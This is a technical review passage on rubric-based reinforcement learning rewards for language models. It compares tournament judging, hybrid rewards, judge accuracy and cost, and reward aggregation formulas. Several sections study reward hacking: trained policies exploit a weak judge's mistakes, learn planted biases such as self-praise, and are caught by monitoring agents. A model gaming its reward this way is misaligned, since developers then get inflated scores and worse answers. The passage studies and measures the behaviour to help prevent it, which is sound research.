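Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to research questions on the web and write reports. After one pass through the data, the model scored 38.6 on Deep Research Bench when the judge gave each rollout one overall score during training, and 42.8 when the judge scored each criterion separately. Comparing every pair of rollouts raised the score to 46.3, and using three tournaments raised it to 52.3. A second judge, not used in training, also preferred all four tournament versions it assessed to every alternative. The differences were smaller on HealthBench Professional, where the best tournament version scored 52.5 and the best method that scored rollouts independently reached 50.6.

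Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, and the results are inconsistent. The score fell from 52.3 with three tournaments to 46.3 with four, although more tournaments should make the ranking more reliable. After a second pass through the data, the score was 47.8 with three tournaments and 55.0 with four. At that point, the best of ten tournament settings led the best alternative by 4.4 points, which is smaller than these differences.

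The ArenaRL experiments show a larger gain. On travel planning, the policy trained with ArenaRL beat a set of reference answers 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a policy trained with ordinary scores. But some of this advantage may come from extra information, because ArenaRL's judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, while the judge giving ordinary scores saw only the final answer.

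Shen and colleagues ran a fairer test by keeping the policy, judge and number of training steps the same. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts and averaged its scores on four benchmarks.

| How the judge assesses rollouts | Calls per group of 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score each | 8 | 54.8 |
| Overall preference for each pair | 28 | 61.5 |
| Pairs on each criterion, weighted average | 112 | 59.8 |
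| Pairs on all criteria in one call, MatrixReward formula | 28 | 62.2 |
| Pairs on each criterion, MatrixReward formula | 112 | 63.0 |

Judging answers by overall preference worked better than comparing them on each criterion separately and averaging the results, and it took a quarter as many calls. MatrixReward did better still. When it judged all the criteria in one call instead of separately, its score fell by only 0.8 points and the judge used 74% fewer tokens.

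Shen and colleagues also applied their formula to independent scores, which isolates the effect of comparing responses. The average fell from 63.0 to 57.9. Most of the drop was on AlpacaEval, from 85.4 to 72.3, while the other three benchmarks fell by 1.4 to 4.3 points. On AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between two responses, and Shen and colleagues used the same judge model in training and on all the benchmarks, so a policy that has learned to win this judge's comparisons has an obvious advantage on AlpacaEval.

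Small differences between these methods probably don't mean much. Shen and colleagues' version of ArenaRL is almost the same as the overall-preference method in the table. Both compare every pair of responses and use the resulting ranks. The main difference is that ArenaRL's judge scores both responses, once in each order, instead of naming a winner. ArenaRL averaged 58.6, and the overall-preference method averaged 61.5. If such a minor change (or chance) can move the average by 2.9 points, MatrixReward's 1.2-point lead over the best competing method is weak evidence for its formula. The gap of nearly seven points between scoring rollouts and comparing them is harder to dismiss.

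### A hybrid reward

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* combines a checklist with overall judgement. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. Another model looks for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and writes code to check them. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately rates the whole response out of ten without seeing the rubric. The reward is:

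reward = (rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1. If the prompt has nothing for a program to check, the code score drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. The weight α starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 800 steps, roughly the whole of training, because, according to the paper, overall scores become less useful once the rollouts are all fairly good. *ArenaRL* describes a similar problem but uses comparisons to address it, while the hybrid falls back on the checklist.

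This schedule can change which response gets the higher reward during training. In the bicarbonate example, B scored 0.81 on the rubric without giving the dose, and C scored 0.55 with the dose but little explanation. Suppose a judge reading the whole answer gives B 0.4 and C 0.8. At the start, the hybrid reward is 0.61 for B and 0.67 for C, so the more useful answer scores higher. After about 270 steps, B scores higher than C, and by the end the reward depends only on the rubric. The paper doesn't test other schedules.

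The ablations compare parts of the reward in two ways. RewardBench 2 tests how well each version picks out good responses, and the other columns show how a 7-billion-parameter policy performed after training. Before training, the policy scored 57.1 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and 50.4 on WritingBench.

| Reward | RewardBench 2 | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
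| Conventional reward model | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the overall score to the rubric added 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 but hardly changed the trained policy. This may be partly because the overall score's weight fell during training, so it had little influence late in the run. Code checks added only 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 but 3.5 on IFEval, where a program can check many of the instructions.

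The writing results don't settle the argument. An overall score from a language model produced a worse writer than the rubric did, even though writing is where overall judgement ought to do best. The conventional reward model, which also judges responses as a whole, produced a slightly better writer than the rubric did, but it made the policy a little worse at following precise instructions. Training on human preferences may teach a reward model something about writing that a prompted judge misses.

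An overall score also seems to work well only with a good judge. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the judge in the table, the overall score alone beat the rubric alone by 3 points on RewardBench 2. With the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rubric did better, 72.2 to 66.3. Two judges are too few to establish a trend, but a weaker judge plausibly gains more from being told what to look for.

In another of the paper's tests, a judge rescored the same responses ten times, using 100 prompts with checkable constraints. The sign of a response's advantage determines whether training reinforces it. That sign changed between scorings 18.6% of the time without the code checks and 11.8% of the time in the hybrid, which includes them.

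### Bias, noise and hidden reasons

A judge choosing between two whole answers can prefer the longer or better-formatted one, as the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* usually did. MatrixReward instructs the judge not to treat length or formatting as evidence unless the criterion concerns them, but a judge may not follow that instruction. Judging separate criteria offers some protection, because extra paragraphs shouldn't affect whether, for example, a response gives the right dose. The judge may still be more generous to a confident, detailed answer.

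Comparing responses also introduces a bias towards whichever comes first or whichever comes second. Suppose response X deserves 7.0 and Y deserves 7.2, but the judge adds half a point to the one it reads first. X wins 7.5 to 7.2 when it comes first, and Y wins 7.7 to 7.0 when Y does. ArenaRL judges each pair in both orders and adds the scores, so Y would win 14.9 to 14.5. Yang and colleagues instead shuffle the rollouts, which takes less compute but only makes the bias random, so X would still win half the time in this example.

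Rankings can also exaggerate trivial differences. With eight rollouts, ArenaRL's reward always gives the top one an advantage of about 1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, however large or small the gap between them. A knockout judge that must name a winner will rank eight identical responses, and GRPO will then train on the result. Under a rubric, identical responses would normally tie, and the policy would correctly learn nothing from them. MatrixReward allows ties, so it avoids this problem if the judge uses them. Comparing answers therefore helps with the noise that Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe only if judges compare similar answers more accurately than they score them.

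Overall judgements are also hard to audit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tournament rewards don't identify particular errors or missing evidence. They attribute the sanitation plan's low reward to poor organisation and awkward phrasing, but their judge returns only the winners' numbers, so nobody can tell whether "Queenship" made any difference. With explicit aggregation, a developer who notices a policy developing an odd habit can look up which criteria rewarded it. An overall judgement gives the developer much less information about the cause.

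Many systems use both approaches. The judges in all three comparison methods read written criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge a whole rubric and asking for a single rating. These systems differ from a strict checklist in how freely the judge can overrule the criteria. Yang and colleagues' judge reads a rubric with importance labels but is also instructed to prefer responses that are accurate, complete and well supported. Such a judge could put response C above B because C gives the dose, even though B meets more of the criteria. It could also put C first because C is shorter, and the reward would be the same.

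## How accurate the judge must be

A judge gets some verdicts wrong, whether it checks a list or weighs the whole answer. Training needs a very large number of verdicts, so developers have to decide how much accuracy is worth paying for. The findings of two studies seem to conflict. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy trained with a cheap judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that some inexpensive judges produced policies about as good as those trained with expensive judges.

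### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, the two runs differed only in the judge. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the other was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model.

A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but never supplied rewards. Before training, the researchers compared several possible judges with the panel's majority vote on responses to 1,000 prompts in each field. The table shows the percentage of all verdicts in each category.

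| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medicine | 90.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Science | 90.8 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |

If a judge wrongly credits 10% of criteria, those mistakes make up a large share of the untrained policy's credit, because that policy met few criteria. By the panel's verdicts, it scored about 25% in medicine. If it met 25 of every 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would miss 6.8 of those and wrongly credit 10.3 others. It would then credit 28.5 criteria in total, and 36% of those credits would be wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, 18% would be wrong.

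To find out what training added to these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 steps. They looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the whole panel rejects criteria with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40%. This measure is cautious because a criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it.

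With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The starting rate of 39% is close to the 36% calculated above, so GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes could explain it but not the rise. When the researchers trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

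Some of the rise may come from the formula itself. Once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, few new credits are genuine, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of them. HealthBench scores are better evidence that the policy got worse. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
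|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, which doesn't match their figures.) With the strong judge, the score levelled off at around 32%. Even so, a developer who used the weak judge and stopped at step 200 would have got three-quarters of the best improvement achieved with the strong judge.

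Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so it is unknown how much these curves would change if training were repeated. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training.

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of 200 prompts, the researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores on met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members scored about 80 in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-4o-mini therefore looks less weak when compared with experts than with the panel, although the expert comparison used responses from older models and different rubrics.

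### Three kinds of mistake

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The paper's examples are abstract, so the ones below are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as using only two of the four patient values that the bicarbonate rubric asks for. The grading instructions explicitly required every part to be met for credit, so better instructions may not solve the problem. Splitting the criterion into separate criteria, as PRBench's rules would require, would probably solve it.

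In 35% of cases, the judge gave credit for something the response never said. For example, a response might recommend a partial correction without explaining why, and the judge may credit it for the explanation anyway because the judge can supply the reason itself.

The remaining 29% were failures of precision. For example, if a criterion requires about 150 mEq over four hours, the judge might accept a response that advises starting with a cautious dose and adjusting it later, because the response is about the right topic.

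GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. In all three cases, a vague or incomplete response gets as much reward as a good one, so training does less to teach the policy the harder behaviour.

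### A signal for when to stop

GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end, so the training reward did not show that the policy had stopped improving. The panel's scores did peak, but getting them requires running three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no outside judge.

It relies on the policy scoring much higher on a rubric when it can read the rubric. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75% with the panel in medicine with the criteria in its instructions and 25% without them. Successful training should make the policy behave more as if it had seen the criteria.

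To measure this, the researchers give the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.9 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A developer would end training when the gap stops shrinking.

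In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was at least 0.91, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Using the gap to choose a checkpoint had only a modest practical benefit. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of panel reward, depending on the size of the policy, while choosing the one with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13%.

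The measure also assumes that the rubric is worth following. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even an accurate judge didn't prevent reward hacking when the rubric left out important faults.

### Twelve judges compared in training

Plesner and colleagues screened 52 judges by comparing their verdicts on HealthBench responses with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%, and the highest figure came from Opus 4.6 itself, run with cheaper settings.

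They then used 12 of the judges to train Qwen3 models with GRPO. The reference judges, Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the trained policies. The table gives HealthBench results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over the three reference judges. The mixed set combines hard prompts with easier ones.

| Training judge | Agreement, hard | Policy score, hard | Agreement, mixed | Policy score, mixed |
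|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34% | 86% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 31% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 28% | 84% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 32% | 82% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34% | 78% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 32% | 78% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8% | 76% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 29% | 77% | 42% |
| Ministral 14B | 72% | 29% | 73% | 41% |
| Mistral 4 Small | 66% | 27% | 66% | 38% |
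| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29% | 67% | 39% |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21% | 49% | 34% |
| None (untrained policy) | | 16% | | 33% |

The judge that agreed most often with the reference judges didn't always produce the best policy. On the mixed set, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as judge scored nine points lower.

Agreement is still informative, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge. Without Qwen3 8B, the table's figures give a correlation between agreement and policy score of 0.86 on the hard prompts and 0.67 on the mixed set. Without LFM2 24B as well, the correlations fall to 0.67 and 0.36. Agreement therefore seems more useful for identifying very poor judges than for ranking decent ones.

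It would probably rank them better if the measurements were more precise. Agreement on the hard prompts comes from only 20 tasks, with roughly 11 criteria each, so a figure of 80% has a standard error of nearly three points. There were also no controlled repeats with different random seeds. Differences of two or three points in either column may be chance.

On PRBench, the choice between most of the judges mattered even less. In finance, six of the eight judges tested produced policies that scored 45% or 46%, up from 23% before training. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI study, agreed with the reference judges on 90% of criteria, but the policy trained with it scored only 38%. It also produced the lowest-scoring policy in law.

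Response length may be part of the reason. The policy could write at most 5,000 tokens, and in the finance run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of responses cut off at this limit rose from 9% to 96%. But responses grew towards the limit with every judge on PRBench, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the judge.

The result for Qwen3 8B is the strangest. Its agreement was close to that of Gemma 4 26B, but the policy trained with it ended up far below its starting point. The judge and the policy were the same model, but self-judging may not be the cause. The same judge also lowered the scores of the policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Goel and colleagues got good results with a frozen copy of the policy as the judge.

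Plesner and colleagues don't know what caused the collapse, and the agreement figure did not predict it. One possible clue is that Qwen3 8B failed to give a verdict on 8.2% of criteria in the screening test, even after three attempts, while most of the other chosen judges always gave one.

The judge LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to random, did the most damage to the smallest policy. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The 8-billion-parameter policy still improved slightly with the same judge.

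### What grading costs

Plesner and colleagues estimated the cost of grading 1,000 HealthBench responses with each judge, at about 12 criteria per response. A training run of 100 steps, with 120 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, produces 96,000 responses. The last column scales their estimates to a run of that size.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 responses | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,800 |
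| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.08 | $8 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the cost difference because Opus and GPT-5.5 judged one criterion per call and reasoned for longer, while the cheaper judges took up to three criteria per call. In the screening test, where every judge used the cheaper settings, Opus cost about 79 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, rather than 296. The researchers never trained a policy with Opus or GPT-5.5 as the judge, so we don't know whether paying more for the judge would have produced a better policy.

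To compare the judges they did use, they calculated how much of the available improvement each one achieved:

uplift = (policy's score − untrained score) / (best policy's score − untrained score)

If the untrained policy scores 20% and the best trained policy scores 40%, a policy that scores 35% has an uplift of 75%, because it gained 15 points and the best policy gained 20. Averaged over HealthBench and the two PRBench fields, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge had an uplift of 95% and scored 1.0 point below the best. This slightly overstates how well Gemma works as a judge, because Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results for all the policies.

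They also tested a rule that a developer could apply in advance, which is to use the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, or the cheapest overall if none qualifies. The rule usually selected GPT-OSS-20B. The average uplift was 82% and the average gap 2.7 points, but on the mixed HealthBench set the uplift was only 46% and the gap 6.2 points. Choosing GPT-OSS-20B over Gemma 4 26B would save about $35 on a run of this size and give up roughly half of the possible improvement.

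Smaller policies did worse still. On the mixed set, training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter policy from 38% to 36% and that of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy from 29% to 26%. Gemma 4 26B raised both scores. So some judges of this size are good enough, but a developer can't assume that any given one is.

### How far both studies can be right

A cheap judge can be accurate. Gemma 4 31B agreed with the three reference judges about 85% of the time, and those judges agreed with each other 84% to 91% of the time, so any judge would struggle to do much better by this measure. GPT-OSS-20B, the cheapest judge in the cost table, agreed with the Scale AI panel on more than 90% of criteria. Plesner and colleagues did not include GPT-4o-mini, the judge that failed in the Scale AI study, among the 12 they used for training, so the studies don't contradict each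 other about any particular weak judge.

The studies also trained for different lengths of time. Plesner and colleagues stopped after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench. At step 100 in the Scale AI study, the policies trained with the weak and strong judges were only 1.1 points apart on HealthBench, and both were still improving. By step 450 they were 3.9 points apart. The studies used similar learning rates and numbers of prompts per step, so their step counts are roughly comparable. Plesner and colleagues may have stopped before the harm became visible, and they say their results don't establish what would happen over longer runs.

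The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a response that meets a criterion gets credit 80% of the time, and one that doesn't gets credit 20% of the time. The better response still earns more on average, so the policy learns the right behaviour over enough rollouts. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which random errors in up to 20% of the rewards for coding tasks lowered final performance by only about a point.

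A judge's mistakes do more harm when they depend on something the policy can control. If a judge accepts any mention of overcorrection as an explanation of why the first correction should be partial, a policy can earn the credit every time by adding one sentence. Training makes that sentence more common, so the judge makes the mistake more often. Wrongly rejecting good responses is also harmful, but training makes those responses rarer, so the mistake happens less often. The judge's error rate can therefore be much higher on the responses the policy writes later than it was before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a judge's mistakes only add noise in a fixed evaluation, but any systematic mistake during training gives the policy an incentive.

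The Handshake results weakly support this argument. For the 8-billion-parameter policies, the rate at which judges credited unmet criteria explained about 4% of the variation in scores, and the rate at which they rejected met criteria explained about 1%. Both figures are small compared with the 43% explained by which judge was used.

Agreement also counts mistakes that have no effect under GRPO, which compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. In the bicarbonate example, the rubric could have an eighth criterion, about when to repeat the blood tests, that none of the four responses meets. A judge that wrongly credits all four with meeting it, but makes no other mistakes, is right on 28 of 32 verdicts (87.5%). The advantages don't change, because every response's reward rises by the same amount.

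A second judge is right on 97% of verdicts. Its only mistake is crediting B with recommending 150 mEq, because B discusses the dose at length. But that mistake ties B with A and raises B's advantage from 0.57 to 0.93, so training reinforces leaving out the dose as much as giving it. In this example, the second judge gives a worse training signal than the first despite its higher agreement. A more useful test would check whether a judge's verdicts, weighted by the rubric, rank several rollouts for the same prompt in the right order.

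### Planting biases in a judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't easily tell which mistakes a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the response against the rubric, and the other looks for a particular feature:

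reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested four features: certain words, a certain format, phrases that bless the reader, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. Because they recorded the rubric score separately, they could see when the policy started optimizing for the bonus instead. They counted hacking as starting when the bonus had noticeably inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

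The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table shows scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for policies trained on VerInstruct, and scores on HealthBench for policies trained on HealthBench.

| Training data | Planted bias | Hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | | | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
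| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | | | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on VerInstruct or the bonus for format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover them in time.

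The odds ratio helps explain when hacking began. It compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On VerInstruct, the odds of self-praise in a good response were about half the odds in a bad one. Rewarding good responses therefore tended to discourage self-praise at first, and the policy was slow to exploit the bonus. The favoured words were slightly more common in good responses, so training reinforced them from the start. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it held across different bonus sizes.

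Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was format, which was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, lowering the HealthBench score to 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. A run that ended at step 100 would have shown no sign of it. This is another reason not to conclude much from short training runs, although the bonus here is probably larger and simpler than most real biases.

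Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs, without the separate rubric scores, and estimates when hacking began. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Hacking may be hard to notice in one response but obvious when early and late responses are compared. The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

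### Making undeserved credit rarer

A developer can also try to make the judge harder to fool without making it larger. Yu and colleagues at Huawei train models to answer questions about images. When a program can check a criterion, their judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and the program compares it with the correct one. The judge doesn't see the correct value or the image, so it can't fill in an answer that the response left out. This addresses one of the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in which the judge gives credit for something that isn't in the response.

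Yu and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. Some of the bad responses discussed the problem without giving a final answer, and others were attempts to trick the judge.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
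| Correct value visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No programmed checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

These reductions of three to four points are modest, and the test measures the judges' verdicts, not the policies that training with each judge would produce. But all three judges were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, and accuracy was slightly higher without the programmed checks. A developer who tested judges only on ordinary responses could have picked one that was easier to fool.

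## How verdicts should be combined into one reward

All the verdicts in the bicarbonate table are correct, yet the weighted sum gives B, which never states the dose, a higher reward than C, which does. A better judge would therefore not have changed the ranking.

Yu and colleagues call the gains in a sum of verdicts mutually compensatory, meaning that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers.

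*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that training will lead models to exploit this weakness, because a sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion however hard it is to meet. With equal weights, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care adds as much to the reward as reminding them to drink water, which a language model can already do.

The paper tests this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

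### A gate on the essential criteria

A gate sets the reward to zero unless the response meets certain criteria. In the table, the gate for the bicarbonate example requires both Essential criteria.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, weighted sum | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Advantage, weighted sum | 1.19 | 0.57 | −0.29 | −1.47 |
| Reward, with gate | 1.00 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Advantage, with gate | 1.46 | −0.92 | 0.38 | −0.92 |

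B and C swap places, so training now reinforces the answer that gives the dose. But the gate also gives B the same reward as D, although B needs only one more sentence to be complete and D is nearly useless.

Giving zero reward to any response that doesn't meet both Essentials can also leave GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. If a policy meets both in one rollout in ten, a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no such rollout, and then every reward is zero. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward for GRPO should vary whenever responses differ in quality, and should keep partial credit rather than reduce it to pass or fail.

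Wrong verdicts also do more damage with a gate. Suppose the judge misses the dose formula in A. Under the weighted sum, A's reward falls to 0.81, but its advantage is still 0.87. With the gate, A gets zero and an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the best answer in the group less likely and reinforces only C. The risk grows with the number of criteria in the gate. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, independently, a perfect response passes a gate of two criteria about 90% of the time and a gate of seven about 70% of the time.

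Some developers use milder gates. Yu and colleagues allow partial scores on each criterion and set the reward to zero if one Essential scores below 0.5 or if two are only partly met, so a response can still earn a reward with one partly met Essential. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, sorts criteria into dimensions. A response that violates a non-negotiable criterion gets a penalty score in that criterion's dimension, but its scores in the other dimensions still count.

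### Criteria with negative weights

One way to handle mistakes that a response should avoid is to restate them as positive criteria, as Gunjal and colleagues did. *V-Rubrics* (2026) also does this, so a verdict of 1 means that the response avoided the mistake. It also cancels the credit for the answer and the other criteria when a violation is confirmed.

Another way is to keep the negative wording but give credit when the pitfall is absent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the judge marks whether the pitfall is present, and the software records 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. The remaining option, used by HealthBench, is a signed sum, which subtracts points for each mistake and divides by the sum of the positive weights only.

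The three are more alike than they look. Let P be the total of the positive weights and N the total size of the negative ones. If a response earns E points on the positive criteria and loses V points for mistakes, the formulas are:

credited absence = (E + N − V) / (P + N)

signed sum = (E − V) / P

Restating the mistake positively gives the same arithmetic as crediting its absence. The signed sum follows from either:

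signed sum = ((P + N) × credited absence − N) / P

The reward formula in *MetaRubric* (2026) makes the same conversion by subtracting an offset from the points for fulfilled criteria and dividing by the remaining weight.

In the bicarbonate rubric, P is 4.4 and N is 0.9. The signed sum gives rewards of 1.00, 0.77, 0.45 and 0.02, instead of 1.00, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.19. Because P and N are constant for a given prompt, switching to the signed sum multiplies every reward by the same positive number and subtracts the same amount from each. Rezaei and colleagues, like many others, standardise the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. This cancels both changes, so the advantages stay at 1.19, 0.57, −0.29 and −1.47.

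This equivalence breaks if negative rewards are clipped to 0, as in one version of the signed sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Suppose one response recognises the severe acidosis but does nothing else on the list, and another does nothing on the list. Their signed sums are −0.14 and −0.20, so clipping gives both a reward of 0 and the policy can't learn that the first is slightly better. This will happen more often with rubrics that have heavy penalties.

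The choice also affects comparisons between prompts. Suppose a second rubric has 4 points of positive criteria and 4 points of penalties. A response that earns half the positive points and makes no mistakes gets 0.50 from the signed sum under either rubric. If the developer gives credit for the absence of mistakes, the response gets 0.58 under the bicarbonate rubric and 0.75 under the second one. A developer who used average rewards to find prompts that were too easy might wrongly discard the second prompt.

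Adding another term to the reward causes a similar problem. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtract up to 0.5 from the reward of very long responses. Under the second rubric, a deduction of 0.5 equals 2 rubric points with the signed sum and 4 with credited absence, so credited absence would put more pressure on the policy to be brief.

For most rubrics, the formula for penalties probably matters less than how few penalties there are. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something and only 8.6% for leaving something out. After training, responses met more of the criteria for containing something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for leaving something out (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, but it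 is hard to list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a compromise between the sum and the gate. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's total weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

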